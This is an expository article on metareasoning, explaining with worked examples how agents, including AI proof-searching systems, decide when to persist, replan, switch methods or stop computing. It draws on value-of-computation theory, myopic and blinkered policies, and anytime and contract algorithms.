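# How goal-directed agents decide to change strategy

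## What a decision to change strategy is

A goal-directed agent is a person, animal or machine that chooses what to do to achieve some outcome. It usually has more than one way to reach the outcome, and its time is always limited, so it also decides whether to continue a line of reasoning, drop a plan or try a different method. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology study these decisions about the agent's own thinking under the name metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) distinguishes reasoning, which is deciding what to do, from metareasoning, which is deciding how to make that decision.

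An AI agent has three hours of computing time to settle whether every whole number has a certain property. It can do this by proving that they all do or by finding one that doesn't. It starts on a proof, and after an hour the argument holds up except for one lemma (an intermediate result) that it cannot establish. It then drops the proof and writes a program that tests numbers one by one for a counterexample. What made it switch, and why after an hour rather than after ten minutes, or never?

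The agents in *OEIS Open* (2026) are much like this one. They are language models that try to prove or disprove conjectures about integer sequences. They have a proof checker, mathematical software and a tool that reports their remaining budget.

### Object level and meta level

Most of the agent's work in the example is at the object level, which covers reasoning about the outside problem (here, the statement) and acting on it. This includes deriving a consequence, checking a case and running the search program. The decision to drop the proof is about the agent's own reasoning, so it is a meta-level decision. The part or process of an agent that makes such decisions is called its meta-controller. It may be a separate program or part of the agent's ordinary reasoning.

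Cox and Raja's *Metareasoning* makes a finer division, into a ground level where the agent acts, an object level where it reasons about those actions, and a meta-level that monitors and controls the reasoning. For questions about strategy, the first two levels can be combined, but it is useful to keep monitoring and control separate because a failure to switch could come from either. For example, an agent can notice that it has spent forty minutes failing to prove a lemma (monitoring) and still do nothing about it (control).

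Researchers disagree about where the meta-level begins. In *An Overview of Meta-Level Architecture*, Genesereth (1983) discussed a robot arm that moves blocks, and he counted only the physical movements as base-level and all the planning as meta-level. Cox and Raja would call most of that planning object-level. *Review of Metareasoning*, a review of the book that Cox and Raja edited, identifies a difficulty that goes beyond terminology. A chess program that picks certain positions to examine more deeply fits their scheme exactly, yet people do not generally call this metareasoning. Much of ordinary computer science would fit too, including the routines a database uses to find an efficient way to answer a query.

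That objection counts against treating metareasoning as a special kind of machinery, but less against using the distinction to sort decisions by what they are about. Choosing which chess position to examine next is a decision about reasoning, even if the code that makes it is simple. This answer requires accepting that a meta-level decision need not involve any reflection or self-awareness, so even a timer can make one.

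### Strategy and goal

A strategy is a method or plan that an agent follows towards a goal and could replace without changing the goal. The agent in the example aims to settle whether the statement is true, and its two strategies are attempting a proof and searching for a counterexample. It would be changing its goal if it gave up on the statement, proved an easier one that nobody asked about, and treated the job as finished.

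However, goals can be nested. While the agent works on the proof, "find a proof" is itself a kind of goal, and the switch abandons it. So whether the agent has changed its strategy or its goal depends on which goal we mean.

Once the goal is specified, we can compare what the agent would treat as success before and after the switch. Suppose an agent stops trying to prove a statement and searches for a counterexample instead. It checks a million numbers without finding one, but discovers a pattern that would supply the lemma missing from its proof. The agent then has good reason to return to the proof if it still aims to settle the statement, but not if it now aims to refute it. It could behave identically under either goal at the moment of the switch, so a single switch is poor evidence of an agent's goal.

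### Four decisions

At the one-hour mark the agent has four broad options:

- It can stop thinking and act, which here means submitting what it has or reporting that it could not settle the statement.
- It can continue with the same lemma.
- It can replan within its method, looking for a proof that avoids the lemma. This often involves backtracking: abandoning a partial solution to return to an earlier point and try another route.
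- It can change method, as it does in the example.

The simplest models of metareasoning give the agent only two options, to act or to reason further. Cox and Raja describe this choice as the most basic decision in the classical work. Their example is a planner that always has a current best plan and must weigh the chance of finding a better one against the time that would take. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) builds its whole problem from the same two options. At every step the agent either improves its plan or follows it, and both carry a penalty.

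Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, add a choice about how the agent thinks. Their meta-level can change the settings of the planning algorithm and, in principle, switch to a different algorithm. Their example is a robot crossing a radioactive area, where pausing to think exposes it to more radiation in some places than in others. The robot therefore has to decide where to think as well as how long.

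Psychologists describe a similar set of options in people. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* (Richardson and Ball, 2024) describes how a reasoner's sense of certainty rises and falls during a task and can trigger a response. People who feel confident tend to carry on, while those who don't may switch strategy, ask for help or give up. Schoenfeld, who studies how people solve mathematical problems, describes a mathematician who could readily recall fewer of the relevant facts than most students could. He came up with many ideas that could have wasted his time, but he succeeded by monitoring his progress and dropping the ones that led nowhere. Knowing mathematics and knowing when to abandon an approach seem to be at least partly separate abilities.

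There is no sharp boundary between replanning and changing method. Whether switching to a proof by contradiction counts as a new method or as replanning the old one depends on how finely one describes methods. In practice, the two differ in how much earlier work the agent can keep. A replanned proof can reuse most of the argument, while a search for counterexamples may use none of it.

In a case reported in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), the mathematician M. Lackenby gave the system an open problem in group theory, and it tried to prove and disprove the result in parallel. It first returned a proof in which a reviewing program had found a flaw. Lackenby saw a clever strategy in the proof and knew how to fill the gap. A controller that abandoned the proof because of the flaw would have lost a good strategy. Running both lines in parallel means the system doesn't have to switch between them,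 but something still has to decide how much effort each line gets and what to do with a flawed result.

An agent can also make the mistake of changing strategy when it should persist, so neither changing nor persisting is in itself a sign of good judgement. *QED* (2026), which presents a system for proving research-level theorems, reports that language models abandon strategies in the middle of hard proofs. This was one of the failures that shaped the system's design. To address it, the system separates planning a proof from carrying it out.

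### Where the decision can come from

Several mechanisms could produce the switch in the example:

- The agent may calculate at that moment, estimating how much an hour on each method would improve its final answer, subtracting the cost (the difference is the value of computation), and taking the best option.
- It may apply a stopping rule, a condition on elapsed time or measured progress that it checks as it goes, such as "stop after twenty minutes without a new result".
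- A fixed trigger may tie one recognizable event, say a failed check of the lemma, to one response, with no weighing of alternatives.
- A learned policy may make the switch likely whenever certain signs of a stuck proof appear, because training shaped the agent's responses that way.
- A separate optimizer inside the agent may search among ways to spend the remaining time and score them by an objective of its own, which need not match the goal of settling the statement.

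Genesereth's paper has examples from both ends of this list. It describes "demons", each a set of trigger conditions with an attached action that becomes available whenever the program's database meets the conditions. To keep the two levels distinct, it also recommends picturing the meta-level as a separate agent whose goal is to observe the base-level agent, work out its ideal actions and modify it to perform them. The interpreter Genesereth gives for the scheme is a short loop that looks up a recommended task, runs it and records that it ran, so describing a program as containing a second agent with a goal does not show that it contains one.

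Real systems mix these mechanisms. The agent in *OEIS Open* works in a loop until it resolves the conjecture or reaches a limit its designers set in advance, typically a spending cap of $50 or $200 per conjecture, with a maximum of 72 hours of working time. Within the loop, the language model can try to prove or disprove the conjecture. The model therefore chooses whether to switch from seeking a proof to seeking a counterexample, while the designers' limits determine when an unsuccessful run ends.

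*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate mixture. It starts from almost the same situation, in which a mathematics agent has a promising proof with one unverified lemma. The agent can attempt the lemma, have the existing argument checked, or abandon the approach. A controller makes this choice. It is a language model that directs other model calls or coding agents, which do the mathematics. In each cycle, the controller updates a short account of what the run has established, proposes possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends out the chosen work. It proposes steps without being given the budget figure, so that it considers valuable ideas before ruling any out for using too much of the budget.

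The weighing stage is a loose calculation made at the moment of choice, in which the model judges in words what each option is worth without computing an exact value. The model learned to make such judgments in training. If the budget runs out first, a fixed rule forces the system to submit an answer it already has. Dahal and colleagues also built a comparison agent with the same workers but no separate controller. It picks each action in a single step from the full history of the run. That agent also makes meta-level decisions, but no identifiable component is responsible for them.

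### Two readings of the question

The question "Where does the decision come from?" can be about which mechanism inside the agent fires at the moment of the switch, or about what process shaped that mechanism.

Three agents might all abandon the proof at exactly sixty minutes. The first estimates its chances at that point and finds the search more promising. The second follows a line of code that says to switch at sixty minutes, which a programmer wrote after working out that proofs of this kind seldom arrive later. The third is a neural network that training has adjusted over thousands of problems, and something in it now responds to an hour without progress. The two readings give different answers for the second agent, because a timer triggers the switch but the timer is there because a programmer judged that continuing was seldom worthwhile. For the third, the history is known (training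 favoured agents that switched at good moments), but the present mechanism is unknown and could be a crude timer or a running estimate of success.

The second agent follows a compiled rule. A designer, evolution or training has already shaped the rule to reflect its advantages and drawbacks, so the agent need not weigh them when it uses the rule. Genesereth uses "compile" in nearly this sense. A programmer first writes the control knowledge as explicit statements that the program reasons with, then turns them into ordinary code, after which the program may do no reasoning about control. Such rules are common. Budd and colleagues note that designers usually set an agent's planning time to a fixed value, based on what they know of the agent and the problems it will face.

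Confusing the readings leads to bad inferences. Even if switching at sixty minutes improved results in training, the agent doesn't necessarily calculate the benefit of switching when it reaches sixty minutes. A simple mechanism also isn't necessarily the product of careless design, since choosing a single number can take a lot of analysis.

### Technical vocabulary

The standard account of a calculated decision uses expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

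EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over the outcomes, and P(o | a) is the probability of o given a. Say that settling the statement is worth 100 and an hour of computing costs 5. If another hour on the proof has a 10% chance of success, its expected utility is 0.10 × 100 − 5 = 5. If an hour of searching has a 25% chance, its expected utility is 20. Stopping scores 0, so an agent that maximizes expected utility switches. (The sum leaves out anything the agent might do in the third hour.)

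A policy is a mapping from situations to actions. The agent may compute this mapping afresh each time or use one stored in advance. Policies are defined for a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of a sequence of choices. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward or cost for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so if it matters how long the agent has been stuck on the proof, the state has to include that time.

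A Markov decision process (MDP) can also model how an agent chooses its computations. In *Learning to select computations*, the states of this meta-level MDP are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. Budd and colleagues define the state as the state of the world together with the internal state of the planner. The agent can either run the planner a little longer, with chosen settings, or take the step the planner currently recommends.

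Two training methods come up repeatedly, and both bear on the second reading of the question, how the mechanism developed. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. An agent trained this way to prove or disprove statements might learn to switch strategies without ever being told when, because runs with well-timed switches earned more reward. Supervised fine-tuning further trains an already trained model to reproduce examples of the desired output, such as written solutions in which the author drops a failing proof at a sensible point.

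Researchers have to look inside a trained network to study a decision under the first reading. A network processes its input through layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from these activations. If h is the list of activations at some point, the probe computes w · h + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, with weights fitted to labelled examples. A probe might predict a few steps ahead that the agent is about to abandon its proof. Success would show that the network contains this information, but not that it uses it.

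Researchers use steering vectors to test whether a network uses a particular direction in its activation space when deciding to change strategy. They pick a direction v, often the average difference between activations with and without the behaviour, and replace the activation h with h + αv while the network runs, where α sets the strength of the change. If this makes the agent abandon proofs it would otherwise have continued, the direction can influence the decision. The network might still make its ordinary decisions in another way, since adding the vector can produce activations that never occur when the network runs normally.

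## What a piece of thinking is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A is worth 10. Action B is worth either 4 or 14, with equal chance, and the agent can find out which by thinking before it chooses. Without thinking, it should take A, because B is worth only 9 on average. If it thinks, half the time it learns that B is worth 14 and takes B, and half the time it learns that B is worth 4 and takes A. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, which is 2 more than it would get by taking A without thinking. If the act of thinking subtracts 0.5 from the payoff, its value is 1.5 and the agent should do it. If it subtracts 3, its value is −1 and the agent should take A straight away.

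The whole gain comes from cases where thinking changes the choice. If B were worth either 4 or 9, the agent would learn just as much but would take A regardless, so even a little effort spent thinking would be wasted. Leaving aside the effort, though, thinking never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that uses evidence correctly. Tuisov (2026) proves this in *Search as Computation Allocation* by noting that the agent can always ignore what it learned and do what it would have done without thinking.

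### From Good to Russell and Wefald

In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues trace this way of valuing thought to 1968, when J. E. Matheson observed that choosing what to compute is itself a decision, which decision theory can analyse in the same way as the purchase of information. The statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control how a chess program searches. He also distinguished two standards of rationality. Type I means following the axioms of decision theory regardless of the cost of reasoning, while Type II takes that cost into account. Whether learning about B costs 0.5 or 3 therefore matters only under Type II.

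Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied the idea to a medical program. In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and the program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. Using a ventilator needlessly could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of fatal pneumonia, but untreated respiratory failure could lead to cardiac arrest. The program's estimate of the probability of failure becomes more precise the longer it computes, but if she is in failure, the delay makes treatment less effective.

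Their expected value of computation (EVC) is:

EVC(r′) = [Σ p(v′ | r′) × u_o(v′) − u_o(v)] − [u_i(r′) − u_i(r)]

Here r is the time and other resources the program has used so far, and r′ is the total it will have used after thinking further. Its present result is v, and the sum runs over the results v′ that it might reach, each with probability p(v′ | r′). The object-level utility u_o measures how good it is to act on a result, and u_i is the utility lost by reasoning. The first bracket is therefore the expected gain from a better result, and the second is the additional loss from further reasoning.

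Horvitz and colleagues also define the value of completing the whole computation instantly, which is the most that further thinking could add. The program should recommend the ventilator only if the probability of failure is above a threshold. If every probability it might reach is above that threshold, completing the computation is worth nothing, however imprecise the present estimate is.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to sequences of computations. Their 1991 definition, as *Learning to select computations* restates it, can be written like this:

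VOC(c, b) = E[U(b_end)] − U(b) − E[total cost]

VOC is the value of computation, c is the computation being considered, and b is the agent's current beliefs. U(b) is the expected utility of the best action given those beliefs. The agent does c, keeps thinking for as long as that is worthwhile, and stops with beliefs b_end. E is an average over the possible results of this thinking, and the total cost includes c and all later computations. Under the accompanying rule, the agent does the computation with the highest VOC, and acts when no computation has a positive VOC.

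### Whose goal is in the formula

The formula depends only on the agent's utility for outcomes and the cost of thinking. A meta-controller that follows it therefore selects longer deliberation, or continues a method it has already started, only when doing so improves the final decision by more than the cost of the extra thinking. If the agent's goals changed so that B's two possible payoffs were 4 and 9, the same controller would stop selecting any thought about B.

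Even the downside of thinking longer can come from the agent's object-level goal. In the ventilator case, delay harms the patient, whose welfare the program is meant to protect. Horvitz and colleagues therefore combine the two terms into a single "comprehensive" utility, which the program tries to maximize.

If a designer sets too large a penalty on each hour of computing, the agent will abandon proofs too soon. It is still comparing the same two quantities as before, but one of them is wrong. An observer might mistake this for an aversion to proofs. Giving up early is therefore weak evidence of a separate objective.

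### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

One computation often matters because of what the agent can do next. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which applies the theory to reasoning by language models, gives the case of a branching plan, where the value of exploring one branch depends on whether the agent will go on to explore others. Hay and colleagues handle this with a meta-level Markov decision process, which has these parts:

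- A state is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far, and these results fix its beliefs. The starting state is an empty list.
- The agent can either run one of the available computations or stop.
- Running a computation adds its result to the list. The probability of each result is the one that the agent's current beliefs assign to it.
- Each computation earns a reward of −c, where c is its cost. Stopping earns the expected utility of the action that now looks best.

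If the agent performs N computations before it stops, the value of a policy is the average of (utility of the chosen action − c × N). The state doesn't include time already spent unless the designer adds a deadline or a budget. The hour the agent has spent on a proof is therefore not in itself a reason to continue or quit. It matters because an hour without progress makes a proof less likely in the next hour and, if there is a budget, because less of it remains.

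A variation on the first example shows the process at work. A is still worth 10. There are two unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and B is worth 14 if they agree and 4 if they differ. The agent can look up either bit at a cost of 0.5. To find the best policy it works backwards from the states where nothing remains to be learned:

| What the agent knows | Payoff if it stops | Value if it continues as well as possible |
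|---|---|---|
| Both bits, and they agree | 14 (take B) | nothing left to learn |
| Both bits, and they differ | 10 (take A) | nothing left to learn |
| One bit | 10 (take A) | 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 11.5 |
| Neither bit | 10 (take A) | 11.5 − 0.5 = 11 |

The agent should look up both bits, for a net gain of 1. But an agent that evaluates only one lookup at a time will look up neither. After it learns one bit, the chance that the two agree is still a half, so B is still worth 9 on average and A is still the better choice. Since the lookup subtracts 0.5 from the payoff without changing the choice, its value on its own is −0.5.

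Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy eventually stops computing, and that the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, perfect information is worth 2 and each lookup costs 0.5, so the limit is four lookups, and the agent needs two.

The average number of simulations has a limit, but the number in a single run may not. In one of their cases, an action succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, and the agent simulates it repeatedly to find out which. When each simulation takes little enough computation, the agent should continue for as long as successes and failures are nearly level, which could be any length of time. No fixed cut-off therefore matches the best policy exactly, but a high one would lose very little because long runs are so rare.

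### Why short-sighted agents give up early

Researchers call an agent myopic, or meta-greedy, if it values each computation as though it had to act immediately afterwards. This is much easier than working backwards through every possible sequence of thoughts, and it gives the right answer when each computation helps less than the one before. It fails when several computations help only in combination. *Learning to select computations* describes an emergency manager who runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not make her confident enough not to evacuate a city, but two or more could.

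Hay and colleagues show that a myopic agent can stop thinking too soon but never too late, because whenever it thinks further, the best policy would too. They also show that its decision to stop is correct if it would also stop in every state that further thinking could lead to. The two-bit problem does not meet this condition, because an agent that learned the first bit would then see that the second was worth learning.

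Mathematical proofs have the same structure. Suppose the agent from the previous section has two hours left. Settling the statement is still worth 100, and each hour of computing subtracts 5. Its proof needs two lemmas, each of which takes an hour and has a 70% chance of success. Proving one lemma doesn't settle the statement, so a myopic agent values the first hour at −5. It still values an hour of searching for a counterexample, which has a 25% chance of success, at 20, so it drops the proof.

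Over both hours, however, the proof is worth more than searching. It is worth −5 + 0.7 × (0.7 × 100 − 5) = 40.5, even if the agent gives up when the first lemma fails. Two hours of searching, with the same 25% chance in the second hour if the first finds nothing, are worth 20 + 0.75 × 20 = 35. So besides stopping too soon, a myopic agent tends to abandon methods that succeed late for methods that might succeed at any moment. It can do this even if it estimates every probability accurately and has no bias against proofs as such.

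The worth of a piece of thinking also depends on the agent's fallback. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, the agent can investigate one action that is worth −1.5 or 1.5, or another that is worth 0.25 or 1.75. It also has a third action whose value it already knows. If the known action is poor, the agent should investigate the first action before the second. If the known action is worth about 1, it should start with the second. An agent therefore can't score each line of thought in isolation and always follow the one with the highest score.

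### Working approximations

Finding the exact value of a computation means considering everything the agent might think afterwards. This can be as hard as solving the original problem, so practical systems estimate the value instead.

The myopic estimate can be good enough. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the single-step assumption "untenable in general" but still used it in a program that plays the board game Othello. The program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method for such games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function to judge positions, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

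Hay and colleagues propose an alternative, the blinkered policy, which lets the agent plan any number of computations as long as they all concern the same action. This is enough for the two-bit problem, where both bits are about B. In simulated choices among 25 actions, it did significantly better than every other method they compared. The myopic agent stopped early because it soon found no single computation that could change its choice. However, the blinkered policy assumes that each computation bears on only one action, which is often false in planning, where two routes may share a road.

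*Learning to select computations* combines quantities that are fairly easy to compute. If more thinking never makes decisions worse on average, the gain from a computation and whatever follows it is at least the gain from acting right after that computation (VOI₁) and at most the gain from knowing everything (VPI). The method takes a weighted mixture:

estimated VOC = w₁ × VOI₁ + w₂ × VPI + w₃ × VPI_sub − w₄ × cost

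VPI_sub is the gain from knowing everything relevant to that computation. The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because the agent may go on to do further computations, which also have a cost. In the two-bit problem, VOI₁ is 0 and VPI is 2 at the start. With weights of 0.25 on VOI₁, 0.75 on VPI, 0 on VPI_sub and 2 on the cost of 0.5, the estimate for looking up the first bit is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent looks it up.

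A training procedure sets the weights by trying different values on practice problems and keeping those that earn the most reward. The finished controller computes the gains afresh each time, but combines them using the weights fixed during training.

In one test, a controller had to decide how long to gather evidence before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. The learned controller came within 5.19% of the best possible performance at every penalty for thinking. It beat the myopic rule by 20.3% on average at the penalties where more than one computation was worthwhile. In a second test, with a choice of two to five actions, it scored 0.6535, and the best possible score was 0.6596. The myopic rule scored 0.60, and a controller that always thought for as long as it could scored only 0.20. The blinkered policy did about as well as the learned controller on these choices, but the learned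 controller did better in planning.

The first test also shows that the error from looking only one step ahead grows as the penalty for each computation falls. At a penalty of 0.1, the myopic value was exactly right. At 0.001, the formula that best fitted the true value put more weight on perfect information (0.76) than on the myopic gain (0.46). When the penalty is high, at most one computation is worth doing, so the agent loses nothing by looking only one step ahead.

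*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* applies the theory to an agent that plans while it moves. For each available move, the planning algorithm keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of reaching the goal, and these limits fall as it plans. The agent assumes that another round of planning will lower each limit by no more than the last round did. It uses this assumption to estimate how likely another round is to change its next move, and how much expected cost the change would save. If the round can't change the move, its estimated value is zero. The method is myopic, but the agent repeats the estimate at every step, so it can decide to think again later.

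The experiments used 100-by-100 grids where wind pushes the agent around. In the simplest world, the method beat every simpler rule at every setting, including rules tuned to that world, such as "plan for n rounds, then go". In another, thinking carried a very high penalty at the starting point, and the agent learned to move somewhere with a lower penalty before planning further. The method did poorly in a third world, where the wind carried the agent away from the goal while it thought. The agent had no record of earlier planning in the unfamiliar cells where it landed, so its rules made it plan another round there, and the wind carried it further away. Planning for one to three rounds at the start and then going worked best in that world. An agent that uses a myopic estimate can evidently still think too much when the estimate is inaccurate or when the agent lacks the data to make one.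 Hay and colleagues' proof that myopic agents never stop too late assumes correct probabilities.

The researchers tried to correct for short-sightedness by projecting the benefits of planning over several rounds. This made matters worse, because each prediction depended on earlier ones and errors accumulated. An agent may therefore do better with a short-sighted estimate that it updates often than with a far-sighted one that it can't make accurately.

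Hay and colleagues tested their approach in the board game Go. The standard method at the time, UCT, used a rule designed for gambling on slot machines to choose which moves to simulate. A gambler has reason to avoid bad machines because they lose him money, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The rule also doesn't specify when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues modified a strong Go program so that it estimated the value of further simulations at each turn, stopped when that value fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations allotted per move on a 9 by 9 board, it won 64% of its games against the version using UCT. A simulation used on one turn was unavailable later in the same game, so the benefit and the drawback of simulating again both depended on the agent's goal of winning.

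### Information gain and decision value

As a shortcut, an agent can choose the computation with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about some quantity. Tuisov proves that information gain equals a computation's myopic value, before subtracting the resources it uses, when the agent's final task is to state probabilities and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. An agent that has to choose an action usually faces a different penalty, and the two measures can then differ by any factor.

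Tuisov's proof uses an agent that must guess two unknown facts. One is the result of a fair coin toss, and the penalty for guessing it wrong is tiny. The other is very probably false, but the penalty for guessing it wrong is large. If the penalties are 0.01 and 1, and the second fact has a 10% chance of being true, learning the coin toss provides 1 bit and reduces the expected penalty by 0.005. Learning the other fact provides about 0.47 bits and reduces the expected penalty by 0.1. An agent that maximizes information gain looks at the coin first, although learning the other fact is worth twenty times as much.

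Conversely, a computation that yields little information can have only a small immediate benefit if the agent's loss depends only on the quantity in question and never exceeds L. Its myopic value, not counting the resources it uses, is then at most L × √(I/2), where I is its information gain in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). With a maximum loss of 1 and a gain of 0.02 nats, the benefit is at most 0.1.

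The guarantee doesn't cover what the agent could do next. In the two-bit problem, the first bit provides no information about whether the bits agree, but looking it up is the first step of the best policy. An agent that valued information about the bits themselves would look up the first bit, but it would value an irrelevant third bit just as highly. An agent makes another form of the myopic mistake when it drops a method because the last step revealed nothing about the answer.

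Tuisov also shows that some familiar search programs act on the value of computation without calculating it. A program looking for a low-cost route has many partial routes it could extend. A common rule, weighted A*, extends the one with the smallest g + w × h, where g is the cost of the route so far, h is an estimate of the remaining cost, and w is a fixed weight. This rule picks the extension with the highest myopic value if the program already has one complete route, each extension is treated as revealing the best route that continues that way, the estimates err in the same way everywhere, and all extensions take equally long. The program itself only multiplies, adds and compares, so it cannot detect when these assumptions fail. If some extensions take much longer than others, the one with the smallest sum may no longer be the best use of the program's time, but the program will still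 choose it.

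## Anytime algorithms and rules for stopping

An agent can interrupt an anytime algorithm at any moment and still have an answer to act on, and that answer tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. For instance, a program that plans a delivery round can start with any tour that visits every address and keep swapping parts of it for shorter ones. If the driver has to leave now, the tour is complete, though it may be long. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988 in work on planning under time pressure, and Horvitz wrote about the same property that year as "flexible computation".

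With an anytime algorithm, the agent only has to decide at the meta-level when to interrupt the running computation, rather than choose among all the computations it could do next.

### The performance profile

A performance profile plots an algorithm's expected answer quality against its running time. Designers usually obtain it by running the algorithm on many sample problems and averaging the results. The table gives two invented profiles. Quality is in the same units as utility, and each minute of planning subtracts 8 units.

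| Minutes | Smooth profile: quality | Quality minus time | Stalling profile: quality | Quality minus time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 32 | 40 | 32 |
| 2 | 60 | 44 | 60 | 44 |
| 3 | 70 | 46 | 62 | 38 |
| 4 | 75 | 43 | 85 | 53 |
| 5 | 77 | 37 | 88 | 48 |

If q(t) is the quality after t minutes, the agent's net result is q(t) − 8t. One more minute changes the net result by q(t + 1) − q(t) − 8, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the answer by more than 8. The agent should therefore stop when the expected gain from the next interval falls below the penalty for the time. On the smooth profile, the gains are 40, 20, 10, 5 and 2, so the agent stops after three minutes. This is the best time to stop because the gains keep shrinking, so no later minute can be worthwhile.

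The rule fails on the stalling profile. The third minute adds only 2, so the agent stops after two minutes with 44 and misses the 53 available at four. This is the same short-sightedness the myopic agent showed, but here it arises within a single algorithm because its curve has a flat stretch. Horvitz and colleagues avoid this problem by stating that the agent should stop when the expected value of computation is negative for every further amount of time, not just for the next interval. Under this condition, the agent continues at two minutes because two more would add 25 and subtract 16.

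A designer can apply either version without looking at the tour, by using the profile and the cost of time to work out a stopping time in advance, such as three minutes, and setting a timer. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein call this fixed allocation in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018). It works well when the algorithm behaves much the same on every problem and the urgency is predictable.

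### Algorithms that need to know the deadline

Some algorithms have no usable answer if they are stopped partway through. Dynamic programming, for example, solves a problem by filling in a table of solutions to smaller problems, and it may have no answer until the table is full. A contract algorithm takes its running time as an input and guarantees a result only when that time is up. An interruptible algorithm can return a result whenever it is stopped, without being given a running time in advance. Angelopoulos and Kamali note in *Contract Scheduling with Predictions* that contract algorithms often use simpler data structures and are easier to build and maintain, which gives designers a reason to use them even when the deadline is unknown.

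A simple way to make a contract algorithm interruptible is to run it with a contract of 1 minute, then start it again with 2 minutes, then 4, then 8, and so on. When interrupted, the agent uses the answer from the longest contract that has finished. If the interruption comes at minute 14, the contracts of 1, 2 and 4 minutes are complete (they took 7 minutes in all) and the 8-minute one is still running, so the agent gets a 4-minute answer. Had it known the deadline, it could have run a single 14-minute contract, which is 3.5 times as long.

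The worst moment for an interruption is just before a contract finishes. Suppose the longest finished contract has length 2ᵏ, so the one in progress has length 2ᵏ⁺¹. That one would finish at

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁺¹ = 2ᵏ⁺² − 1

minutes. The interruption therefore comes before 2ᵏ⁺² − 1, and dividing by 2ᵏ gives a factor below 4 − 1/2ᵏ. However long the agent runs, the overhead stays under four, provided that the first contract has had time to finish.

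Doubling is also the best growth rate. If each contract is a times as long as the one before, the same sum gives a worst-case factor of a²/(a − 1), and

a²/(a − 1) − 4 = (a − 2)²/(a − 1),

which is never negative for a greater than 1 and is zero only at a = 2. Growing by 1.5 or by 3 gives a factor of 4.5 either way. Slow growth spends too much time on short contracts, and fast growth leaves too long a wait for the next result. No schedule of any other shape beats four on a single processor. One can think of the factor as a price in hardware: a computer four times as fast, with no idea when the interruption will come, does at least as well as the slower one that was told.

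A rough prediction of the deadline can reduce this factor. A medical program, for example, may be likely to get its query shortly before a scheduled operation. If the designer shifts the doubling schedule so that a contract ends exactly at the predicted time, that contract has taken up about half the elapsed time, and the factor is about 2. But if the query comes a second early, the largest contract is still unfinished and the factor rises to nearly 4. A sensible schedule therefore finishes the largest contract somewhat before the predicted time, by a margin that depends on how wrong the designer expects the prediction to be.

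Angelopoulos and Kamali also calculate how much yes-or-no questions about the deadline can help. If all n questions are answered truthfully, the best achievable factor is 2 to the power 1 + 1/2ⁿ for a schedule that must still guarantee a factor of four when the answers are wrong. One question lowers the factor from 4 to about 2.83 and a second lowers it to about 2.38, so most of the benefit comes from the first few questions.

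If the designer has probabilities for the deadline instead, *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999) shows how to choose the sequence of contracts that gives the best expected result. This guarantee is about the average result and holds only if the probabilities are right.

### When to look at the answer

A profile is an average, so it may not fit the problem being solved. For example, the smooth profile has an expected quality of 60 at two minutes. Suppose that in half of cases the tour has reached 50 by then and another minute will add 16, while in the other half it has reached 70 and another minute will add 4. Suppose too that the driver leaves by the end of the third minute.

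An agent that doesn't measure the tour's quality expects an average gain of 10 from continuing, minus 8 for the time used, so it continues and nets 2 on average. An agent that measures first continues only in the first case, where it nets 8, and stops in the second, where it nets 0. Its average is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. Measuring therefore raises the average net gain by 2, and if it takes more than 2 units' worth of time, the agent should run the third minute without measuring.

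In 2001 Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein turned this into a general method. In place of a single curve they used a conditional profile, P(q′ | q, Δ), the probability that an answer of quality q now will have quality q′ after a further time Δ. The value of having an answer of quality q at time t is then the best the agent can do over all choices of Δ and these two options:

- run for Δ and stop without looking, for an average result of Σ P(q′ | q, Δ) × U(q′, t + Δ);
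- run for Δ and look, for an average result of Σ P(q′ | q, Δ) × V(q′, t + Δ) − C.

U is the utility of acting on an answer of a given quality at a given time, V is the value being defined, and C is the utility lost by making a check. Stopping at once is the first option with Δ = 0. As in the two-bit problem, the calculation runs backwards from the latest possible time. It produces a table that gives, for each combination of quality and time, how much longer to run and whether to check at the end of that run. Checks are more frequent where they are more likely to change the decision.

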